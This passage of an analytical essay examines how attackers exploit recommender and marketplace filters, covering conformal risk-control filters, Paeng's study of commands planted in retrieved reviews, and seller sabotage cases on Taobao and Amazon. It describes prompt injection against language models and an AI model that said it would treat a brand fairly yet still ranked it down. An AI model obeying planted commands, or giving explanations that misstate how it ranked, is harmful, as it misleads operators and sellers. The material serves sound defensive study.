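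Replacing suspicious items worked better than deleting them all. On MovieLens under attack, the full method scored 13.8%, compared with 10.9% for a version that only deleted them. But replacement could also let an attacker add a product to a real customer's history. Suppose Ana's history contains a guitar, a strap and a garden hose she clicked on by accident. RETURN may replace the hose with whatever customers most often choose alongside guitars and straps. If the capo's seller has created enough fake profiles with guitars, straps and capos, the replacement could be his capo. The recommender would then treat Ana as someone who had already chosen it, although the seller couldn't edit her history himself.

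Ning and colleagues found that RETURN still worked after they added false entries to the data it draws on, at rates of up to 30%. They didn't test an attacker who chose the false entries to control the replacements.

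## A filter with a statistical guarantee, and the 1% of users who can tighten it

Platforms also filter unmanipulated content that some users don't want to see. Video apps often have a "Not Interested" button for this, though pressing it may achieve little. Among people who had reported videos on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, about 8% later saw a video they had already reported. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that uses such reports to limit unwanted content, and proves that the limit holds on average. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) audits this design and finds that a coordinated 1% of users can make the filter so strict that everyone else's recommendations get much worse.

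### From reports to a threshold

The filter works with any trained recommender. A model gives each video a safety score for each user, such as the estimated probability that the user won't report it. The filter removes videos that score below a threshold $\lambda$, and the recommender fills the list from the rest.

To choose $\lambda$, the platform sets aside a calibration set of $n$ users whose reports it already has. Let $R_j(\lambda)$ be the share of user $j$'s list that she reported when the threshold is $\lambda$. The platform picks

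$$\hat\lambda = \min\Big\{\lambda : \frac{1 + R_1(\lambda) + \dots + R_n(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\},$$

which is the lowest threshold that brings the average of these shares, after a small correction, down to $\alpha$. The correction is the extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator. The platform sets $\alpha$ to the share of unwanted content it is willing to accept.

This method is called conformal risk control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that it keeps the next user's expected share of unwanted content at or below $\alpha$. Suppose the next user is Ana. If the platform already knew her reports, it could choose a threshold that brings the average share over all $n+1$ people down to $\alpha$. If Ana is no different from the others, she is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so her expected share is at most $\alpha$ too. The platform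 doesn't know her reports, so it assumes the worst case, that she would report everything, which adds $1/(n+1)$ to the average. This assumption can only make the threshold stricter, which cannot raise her share, so the bound still holds.

The correction matters when there are few calibration users. With $\alpha = 0.025$, the average reported share can be at most 0.0248 with 4,000 users and 0.0152 with 99. With fewer than 39, even an average of zero is too high, so the filter goes to its strictest setting.

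The most important assumption is that calibration users resemble future users. Formally, the $n$ calibration users and the new user must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling all $n+1$ people would not change the probabilities. The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and the new user, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a person with unusual dislikes may see far more unwanted content than $\alpha$.

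The last step of the proof requires that a stricter threshold never raise anyone's share of unwanted content. Removing videos can raise that share, although De Toni and colleagues argue that it can't. Suppose Ana's list has two videos, a low-scoring one she wants and a high-scoring one she doesn't. Removing the first raises the unwanted share from a half to 1. De Toni and colleagues mention a standard repair, which treats the risk at each threshold as the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers another guarantee, which depends on how stable the choice of threshold is when the data change slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without some such repair, the expected share of unwanted content can come arbitrarily close to 1.

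### Filling the gaps with repeats

Earlier methods of this kind, such as the one in *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees*, return a set of items guaranteed to contain mostly good ones. A filter that only removes videos may leave a very short list. If the video Ana would report has the highest score, the filter can't remove it without removing everything else.

De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and didn't report. This is mostly safe. In their Kuaishou data, people reported only 0.11% of repeated videos on the second viewing after not reporting them on the first. They had usually skipped the videos they later reported, so the filter repeats only videos that the user spent time on.

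In tests with lists of 20, the filter kept unwanted content at or below the target with all four scoring models. Filling the gaps preserved nDCG better than leaving them empty, but recall fell either way, because the filter also discards new videos that people would have liked. When the researchers allowed any unreported video to return, including skipped ones, unwanted content exceeded the target. *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* describes a later version of the study in which the filter also reduced unwanted content by a controllable amount on music-streaming data.

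The 2025 tests already showed that a few users have a large effect on the threshold, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. Of the 7,601 people in the Kuaishou sample, all of whom had reported something, 60% had reported fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw. The people who reported more pushed up the threshold for everyone, so those who rarely reported anything got a stricter filter than they needed.

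### How false reports use up the allowance

Suppose genuine users would report 2% of the videos an unfiltered recommender shows them, and the platform sets $\alpha$ at 0.025. The filter has nothing to do. Then 1% of the accounts in the calibration set start reporting every video they see. Ignoring the small correction, the measured risk becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0298.$$

This is above $\alpha$, so the platform has to raise the threshold. If the attackers keep reporting everything, the filter must lower the genuine users' share to $(0.025 - 0.01)/0.99$, or 0.0152.

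| Accounts that report everything | Measured risk before tightening | Highest share allowed for genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |
| 0.5% | 0.0249 | 0.0201 |
| 1% | 0.0298 | 0.0152 |
| 2% | 0.0396 | 0.0051 |
| 2.5% | 0.0445 | 0 |

At 0.5%, the attackers have no effect because the platform had allowance to spare. At 2.5%, they use up the whole allowance by themselves, and the filter moves to its strictest setting.

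With 1% of accounts attacking, genuine users see slightly less unwanted content, about one fewer unwanted video in every ten lists of 20. They also lose videos they wanted, and how many depends on how good the safety scores are. If the scores were no better than chance, the filter would have to remove about a quarter of every list, or nearly five videos, almost all of them wanted. Better scores would reduce that number, but any wanted video the filter removes because of the attack is an induced false positive.

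The audit includes a general theorem. If a calibration set of $Q$ users contains $K$ attackers whose average risk is $r_{\text{adv}}$, then the expected risk for genuine users is at most

$$\max\left\{0,\; \alpha - \frac{K}{Q+1}\, r_{\text{adv}}\right\}.$$

For 40 attackers among 4,000 users, with $\alpha = 0.025$ and $r_{\text{adv}} = 1$, this gives 0.0150. The correct figure is the 0.0152 above. The proof divides the genuine users' total risk by all 4,000 users instead of the 3,960 genuine ones, which makes little difference when attackers are so few.

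A single account among 4,000 can change the average by at most 0.00025, but genuine users report so little that small changes matter. In two groups of videos that De Toni and colleagues examined in the audit, people reported only about 0.2%. Suppose the whole platform had this rate and set $\alpha$ at 0.0015 to cut it by a quarter. With 4,000 genuine calibration users, the correction for the unknown next user raises the cut to 37%. If 40 of the 4,000 are attackers who report just a tenth of their lists, the cut rises to 87%.

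### Which videos to report

Attackers who report videos at random lose influence as the threshold rises, because the videos they reported start to disappear from their own lists and the measured risk falls. Attackers do best by reporting the videos with the highest safety scores, which the filter would remove last. A platform normally keeps these scores secret, so De Toni and colleagues treat this strategy as a worst case. They also tested strategies that need only what users can see, such as reporting the most-liked videos, the videos at the top of the list, or every video with a certain tag.

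The experiments used Kuaishou data with roughly 4,000 calibration users. The attackers reported 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw, and the platform aimed for a 25% cut in unwanted content. Attacks by 1% of users, or about 40 accounts, lowered nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. De Toni and colleagues calculate the loss by subtracting one nDCG score from another, so the 20% appears to mean 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original score were 0.50, the relative loss would be 40%.

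Even eight accounts could do considerable damage by reporting a tenth of the videos they saw. When they chose the videos with the highest safety scores, nDCG fell by about 0.10 and recall by about 0.60. When they chose the most-liked videos, the losses were about 0.02 and 0.10. The strategies that don't need the secret safety scores had little effect when attackers reported less than 1% of what they saw. An attacker therefore has to either report conspicuously often or reconstruct the scores, which researchers have shown to be possible for some recommenders.

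Much of the loss comes from repetition. When 1% of users reported the tenth of their videos with the highest safety scores, other users had already seen up to 80% of the videos recommended to them. People sometimes press "Not Interested" because they are bored with repeats, so the attack could provoke genuine reports that tighten the filter further. De Toni and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

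Leaving frequent reporters out of the calibration set would protect the threshold from the most conspicuous attackers, but it would also exclude the genuine users who have the most to gain from the filter. In the Kuaishou sample, 3.9% of people reported at least 1% of the videos they saw. Without them, the calibration set would no longer represent all users, and the guarantee wouldn't cover the people left out. Replacing the average with a median, which protected item ratings earlier, wouldn't work because most users report nothing in a typical list of 20. The median would be zero, and the filter would never act.

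### Why the guarantee survives the attack

False reports don't break the guarantee, because the guarantee only sets an upper limit on unwanted content. The reports raise the measured risk above the genuine risk, so the filter removes more content. In the experiments, genuine users saw much less unwanted content under attack than the platform's promised limit allowed.

To break the guarantee, an attacker would instead have to make the measured risk too low. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) studies such attacks on classifiers, in which altered calibration data make the system reject correct answers more often than promised. On a video platform, the attacker could add accounts that never report anything. If such accounts make up a share $b$ of the calibration set, the genuine users' risk can rise to $\alpha/(1-b)$.

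This takes far more accounts. Silent fakes would have to make up a sixth of the calibration set to raise the limit from 0.025 to 0.03, whereas 1% of accounts reporting everything lowers it to 0.0152. This is because a silent account is only 0.025 below the permitted average, while an account that reports everything is 0.975 above it. The filter is therefore fairly resistant to attacks on its guarantee but very sensitive to attacks on recommendation quality.

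*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) separates these two weaknesses for classifiers that return a set of possible answers. A set is "coverage reliable" if an attacker can't remove answers from it, and "size reliable" if an attacker can't add any. If an attacker fills a set with every possible answer, it is certain to contain the right one, but it is useless. Similarly, a list of only old videos can satisfy the limit on unwanted content and still be poor.

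Whether the filter makes the platform more vulnerable therefore depends on which of the three kinds of loss we measure. If the undefended recommender doesn't use "Not Interested" reports, the attackers' reports can't change anyone else's list. With the filter, the same reports can lower nDCG by 0.20, on top of any loss the filter causes when nobody is attacking. So when we measure general quality and attackers can only press this button, $V_F$ is greater than $V_0$. The limit on unwanted content is an improvement, but it doesn't protect against this loss.

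Scholten and Günnemann defend classifiers by splitting the calibration data into parts, calibrating on each part separately and taking a majority vote. A platform could similarly split its users into groups and use the median of the groups' thresholds. To withstand attackers who make up 1% of users and spread themselves as widely as possible, however, more than half of the groups must contain no attacker, so each group must have fewer than 50 users, however large the platform is. In groups of 49 with $\alpha = 0.025$, the correction for the unknown next user is 0.02, so the average reported share can be only 0.005. The defence would then make the filter stricter than the attack in the example did.

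### Reporting a topic doesn't bury it

The attackers may care more about suppressing one kind of video than about general quality. De Toni and colleagues tested this with accounts that reported every video with a particular tag, about 10% of the videos they saw. Other accounts reported the same number of videos at random. The two attacks had about the same effect on how often genuine users saw videos with that tag, whether the attackers made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of users.

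This happens because the filter's calibration counts how many videos each person reported, not which ones, and uses all the reports together to set a single threshold, $\lambda$. If the attackers report every cooking video, the threshold rises for all topics. The filter then removes football videos with low safety scores and keeps cooking videos with high ones.

This protection depends on the safety scores staying the same. The experiment used a scoring model trained before the attack. A platform that retrained the model on new reports might teach it that people dislike cooking videos, and targeted reporting could then work.

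A stricter threshold can also hurt some topics more than others, even if the attackers can't choose which. De Toni and colleagues compared two groups of videos that people reported at the same rate, about 0.2%. The scoring model gave one group a slightly lower average safety score, 0.576 compared with 0.604. When the platform aimed to halve unwanted content, with no attackers, the lower-scoring group lost nearly 30% of its exposure while the other group's exposure stayed fairly stable. Someone who wanted to harm the lower-scoring group could probably do so by reporting anything that raises the threshold.

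### A threshold for each user

De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate threshold for each user from that user's own history. The formula stays the same, but the average covers only Ana's data and $n$ becomes the number of entries in her calibration set. Forty accounts that report everything would then tighten only their own filters.

Under the strongest attack, with 1% of users attacking, personal thresholds raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with the shared threshold, and they reduced the number of repeated videos by about 99%. The filter replaced only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in a list on average and still met the targets for unwanted content.

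Part of this improvement is probably unrelated to the attack. The gain of 0.3 in nDCG is larger than the loss of 0.20 that De Toni and colleagues attribute to 1% of users, although the two figures may come from different targets for unwanted content. Personal thresholds also mean that people who rarely report anything no longer get a filter tightened by frequent reporters acting in good faith. Comparing the two designs without attackers would show how much of the gain comes from this.

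Personal thresholds need a lot of data from each person. Ana needs at least 39 calibration entries at $\alpha = 0.025$, and at least 666 at $\alpha = 0.0015$, before any threshold below the strictest can satisfy the formula. Useful reports are even scarcer. The median person in the Kuaishou sample watched 4,623 videos in a month and, at fewer than one report per 1,000 videos, would make fewer than five reports. The guarantee also assumes that Ana's future tastes resemble her past ones, so it may fail if she takes up a new hobby or tires of an old one.

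New users have no history, so De Toni and colleagues suggest starting them with a preset threshold, or with one borrowed from friends or people with similar behaviour. Borrowing would again expose Ana to attackers, because a fake account could imitate her tastes, as the capo seller's first profile did, and then report everything. A preset threshold avoids this problem, but Ana has no personal guarantee until the platform has collected enough of her own data to replace it.

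## Getting a competitor's product filtered out

Reporting every cooking video didn't suppress cooking videos because the reports only moved a threshold that applied to all topics. Many marketplace filters evaluate each product separately, so an attacker can target one. If the attacker can make a rival's product look manipulated, the filter will remove it. This is an induced false positive, like those in the rating data, but the shop loses a whole product instead of a few ratings.

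Suppose the guitar shop shows Ana three products, and the capo ranks fourth.

| Place | Before | After the filter removes the picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuner | Tuner |
| 2 | Strings | Strings |
| 3 | Picks | Capo |
| 4 | Capo | Cable |

The capo's seller posts one review of the picks that praises them and includes a command for any AI model reading it to rank them first. The shop's filter detects the command and removes the picks, so the capo moves onto Ana's list. The picks have hundreds of genuine reviews, so without the filter, one more review, good or bad, would not have pushed them off the list. With a budget of one review and a harm of 1 if the capo reaches the list, $V_0$ is 0 and $V_F$ is 1.

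A better detector can make this attack more reliable. SCI-Defense's random mistakes would move a fourth-placed product into the top three about 3.6% of the time, but a seller who could append a fake review to a rival's listing might achieve the same result 96% of the time. Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

The attack helps most when a product ranks just outside the list. A product in tenth place would need the filter to remove seven higher-ranked rivals to reach the top three.

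### Commands that hurt the brand they praise

Paeng (2026) found in *The Injection Paradox* that planted text can have this effect even without a separate filter. Paeng gave language models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Four of the documents covered the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product, and Paeng inserted commands into one of them telling the model that it must recommend Edifier.

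The table shows how often Edifier reached the top two. GPT-4o-mini is an OpenAI model, and the Claude models come from Anthropic.

| Model | Trials per condition | Clean documents | Persuasive wording only | Commands only | Commands, persuasive wording and longer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
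| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The commands alone lowered Edifier's rate from 26% to 8% on Sonnet and from 54% to 8% on Opus. The fall from 54% to zero reported in the paper's abstract is for Opus in the last column, where the altered document was also three times as long and had a sensational opening.

In Paeng's account, the model's own training acts as the filter. Safety training teaches a model to resist manipulative instructions, and here it may also have taught the model to avoid the brand that the instructions promote. The models recommended other earbuds and never refused to answer, so operators had no flag to review.

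To test whether Edifier had only lost the benefit of one document, Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand. Opus still recommended Edifier in 28% of trials, far more often than when the document contained the commands, which suggests that the penalty spread to the brand's three clean documents. The evidence for this is much weaker for Sonnet, which recommended Edifier in 8% of trials whether the document was replaced or contained the commands. In Sonnet's case, Edifier may have lost only that document's benefit.

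Paeng had no version of Opus without safety training to use as the undefended system, so it is hard to say whether that training makes these systems more vulnerable. The GPT models aren't a substitute, since OpenAI trains its models for safety too. Haiku is also a safety-trained Claude model, yet the commands made no clear difference to it. Paeng acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of model size.

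### Would a competitor gain?

Paeng suggests that a seller could plant commands in a competitor's documents but doesn't test this attack, although one experiment comes close. When an Apple document contained the commands and the persuasive text, Opus recommended Apple's earbuds in 42% of trials instead of 76%. But a seller of Edifier earbuds would have gained nothing, because Edifier's rate went from 54% to 46%, a change that could be due to chance.

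Similarly, when Edifier disappeared from Opus's recommendations, Apple, Samsung and Sony took 87 of the 100 places. The attack can hurt a small brand badly, but well-known brands may benefit instead of the small competitor who planted the commands. It also seems to work less well on some brands. The same treatment lowered Samsung's rate on Opus from 34% to 20% and raised it on Sonnet from 28% to 40%, but neither change is statistically significant.

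An attacker would also have to know which model the platform uses. All four GPT models that Paeng tested recommended Edifier more often after the injection. When the commands were in a longer document, GPT-5.4's rate of recommending Edifier rose from 24% to 82%, so an attacker who tried to frame a rival on that model would end up promoting the rival's product.

An attacker would probably publish a new blog post about the rival instead of altering an existing one. The rival's clean documents would all remain, and the search system might never retrieve the new post. Paeng's tests don't cover either of these difficulties for the attacker.

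### Asking the model to be fair

Paeng tried several additions to the prompt to undo the damage from the commands, with 50 trials for each.

| Added to the prompt | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| Warning about advertising, spam and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning to ignore injected commands | 20% | 6% |
| The same warning and a list of specifications to judge by | 34% | 6% |
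| The list of specifications alone | 36% | 22% |
| Examples of a tainted and a clean document | 0% | 2% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 0% |
| Request to check each document for commands first | 4% | 0% |
| *Clean documents, nothing added* | *54%* | *26%* |

No addition brought Edifier back to its clean rate, although Sonnet's 22% is only two trials short of it. The list of specifications may have helped for a reason unrelated to the attack. Edifier's specifications are competitive, so the list might have raised its rate with clean documents too, but Paeng didn't test this.

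With the last addition, Opus reported the commands in every trial, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would ignore them and treat Edifier fairly. Yet it recommended Edifier in only two of 50 trials (4%), compared with 72% when the documents were clean and the request for reasoning was different. An operator who read the model's explanations would have no reason to suspect that the commands had affected the ranking.

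### The seller who bought from his rival

Marketplace sellers have framed competitors for years without using language models. The best-documented case comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, where some sellers pay people to buy their products because the number of sales affects a shop's ranking. Taobao looks for sudden surges in sales and penalises shops that appear to be cheating.

Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence* describes how Dong Zhichao, who ran a business that checked academic work for plagiarism, hired a student, Xie Wenhao, to buy 1,500 items from a competitor called Paper Pass. Dong expected Taobao to mistake the purchases for Paper Pass's own fraud. Taobao did, and lowered Paper Pass's search ranking. Another Sixth Tone report, evidently about the same case, mentions fake reviews as well as fake purchases. A court in Nanjing found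 both men guilty.

Without the filter, Dong's 1,500 purchases would have helped his rival, Paper Pass, by giving it revenue and improving its ranking. Because of the filter, they instead cost Paper Pass nearly 160,000 yuan (about $23,000), according to court documents.

The penalty usually lasts a month, but Taobao shortened it to five days after Paper Pass contested it. If the loss was about 32,000 yuan a day, a 30-day penalty would have cost about 960,000 yuan, so the appeal prevented most of the damage.

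### Proven cases and allegations

Courts have also dealt with sellers who made false complaints against rivals. In 2019, the Hangzhou Internet Court awarded 2.1 million yuan to a Taobao sportswear seller after a competitor used forged trademark documents to complain about the seller's goods, according to Rouse's *杭州首起电商恶意投诉案宣判*.

Hadis Nuhanovic was sentenced to 20 months in prison in 2023 for his part in a scheme to bribe Amazon employees. He and others filed a false intellectual property complaint that led Amazon to suspend a competitor, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. Joseph Nilsen, another participant, received 18 months. He manipulated reviews of competing products and attacked other sellers' listings, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023).

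Fake reviews can hurt a rival even without a filter. Amazon (2024) describes a broker in China who sold negative reviews to lower the ranking of competitors' products. One allegation in the US indictment is closer to Dong's method. Digital Commerce 360 reports that $5,000 would buy a "takedown", in which consultants bought a competitor's product and left feedback that they knew would make Amazon suspend it. *Six Amazon Sellers, Consultants, Lawyers, and Employees Have Charges Filed Against Them*, a summary on the trade blog EcomCrew, adds that the defendants allegedly sabotaged rivals with extremely positive reviews. The convictions don't by themselves establish these details.

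The best-known story of fake positive reviews planted on a competitor's product comes from journalism, not a court. Newser's *Forget the Police, Amazon Court Is the One to Fear* summarises an article in The Verge about Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. He noticed suspicious five-star reviews on one of his products and reported them as fake. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews and removed his listings. Longreads quotes the article's conclusion that Amazon's crackdown on fake five-star reviews gave sellers a way to attack each other by planting them.

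A more recent allegation remains unresolved. In PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*, a seller blames a competitor for a series of hostile orders, one-star ratings and counterfeit complaints in 2026. Amazon restored his listing after he supplied invoices, then suspended his whole account. An Amazon representative suggested instead that the brand's owner might require written permission to sell its goods, which invoices don't prove.

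Small sellers are especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. According to PPC Land, Amazon sellers risk losing their accounts if more than 1% of their orders lead to negative feedback, guarantee claims or card disputes. A shop with 200 trouble-free orders would exceed that limit after three hostile orders, while a shop with 20,000 would exceed it after 203.

### Discounting the evidence and keeping the product

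A platform can ignore suspicious evidence without punishing the product. Taobao could have left the 1,500 purchases out of Paper Pass's sales count and ranked the shop as before, and Dong would have gained nothing. If the platform discards only fake evidence, the proof about filters that delete only fake data applies again.

For the earbuds, this would mean deleting the commands before the model makes its recommendation and keeping the rest of the document. On Opus, Edifier would return to its clean rate of 54%, compared with 28% if the platform replaced the whole document with one about another brand. Paeng didn't test such a step, but Opus easily found these commands when asked to. Subtler ones might be harder to find.

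The drawback is that dishonest sellers have less to fear. A seller caught buying fake reviews for his own product would lose only what he paid for them, and he could try again. To deter him, the platform has to penalise him, which requires knowing that he was responsible.

### Finding out who did it

Anyone can buy, review or complain about a product, but normally only the seller can edit its listing. A platform could therefore penalise sellers for manipulated listings but only give less weight to manipulated reviews. However, a manipulated listing doesn't prove that the seller manipulated it. According to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*, some participants in a bribery scheme defaced other sellers' listings. The platform would need a reliable record of who made each edit.

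Taobao's case shows that a platform can trace an attack to its source, but the investigation took longer than the decision to impose a penalty. The people handling a complaint may also lack the necessary data. Amazon's representative told the UK seller that limited access to buyers' information made it almost impossible to help with their conduct.

If a person checked each case before removal, the platform would have time to investigate. But tracing the source of a review would take much longer than the one-minute checks considered earlier, and an attacker could lengthen the queue by planting evidence on many products. Meanwhile, manipulated products would stay on sale. That delay may be acceptable for a suspicious review but not for a product that might injure someone. According to the indictment in *United States v. Rosenberg* (2020), Amazon sometimes suspends products temporarily while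 it inspects them for safety.

Human reviewers can be corrupt, too. The U.S. Attorney's Office reports in *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees* that Nilsen and another defendant admitted conspiring to bribe Amazon employees to reinstate suspended sellers and attack other merchants.

### What an appeal can repair

Appeals can shorten a wrongful penalty, as they did for Paper Pass, but they can be awkward for an innocent seller. According to the indictment, Amazon may require a "plan of action" that explains what caused the misconduct and how the seller will fix it. A seller framed by a competitor has no misconduct to explain and may not know who was responsible. Professional help is also expensive. The consultant Plansky turned to charges $2,500.

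In October 2025 Amazon introduced a further appeal, called Seller Challenge, for members of one of its seller programmes. PPC Land reports that sellers can use it only after an ordinary appeal has failed, that Amazon promises a review within 48 hours, and that each seller gets three challenges in six months. The process doesn't protect a seller while an attack is still under way, and a competitor who keeps planting evidence could force the seller to use up all three challenges.
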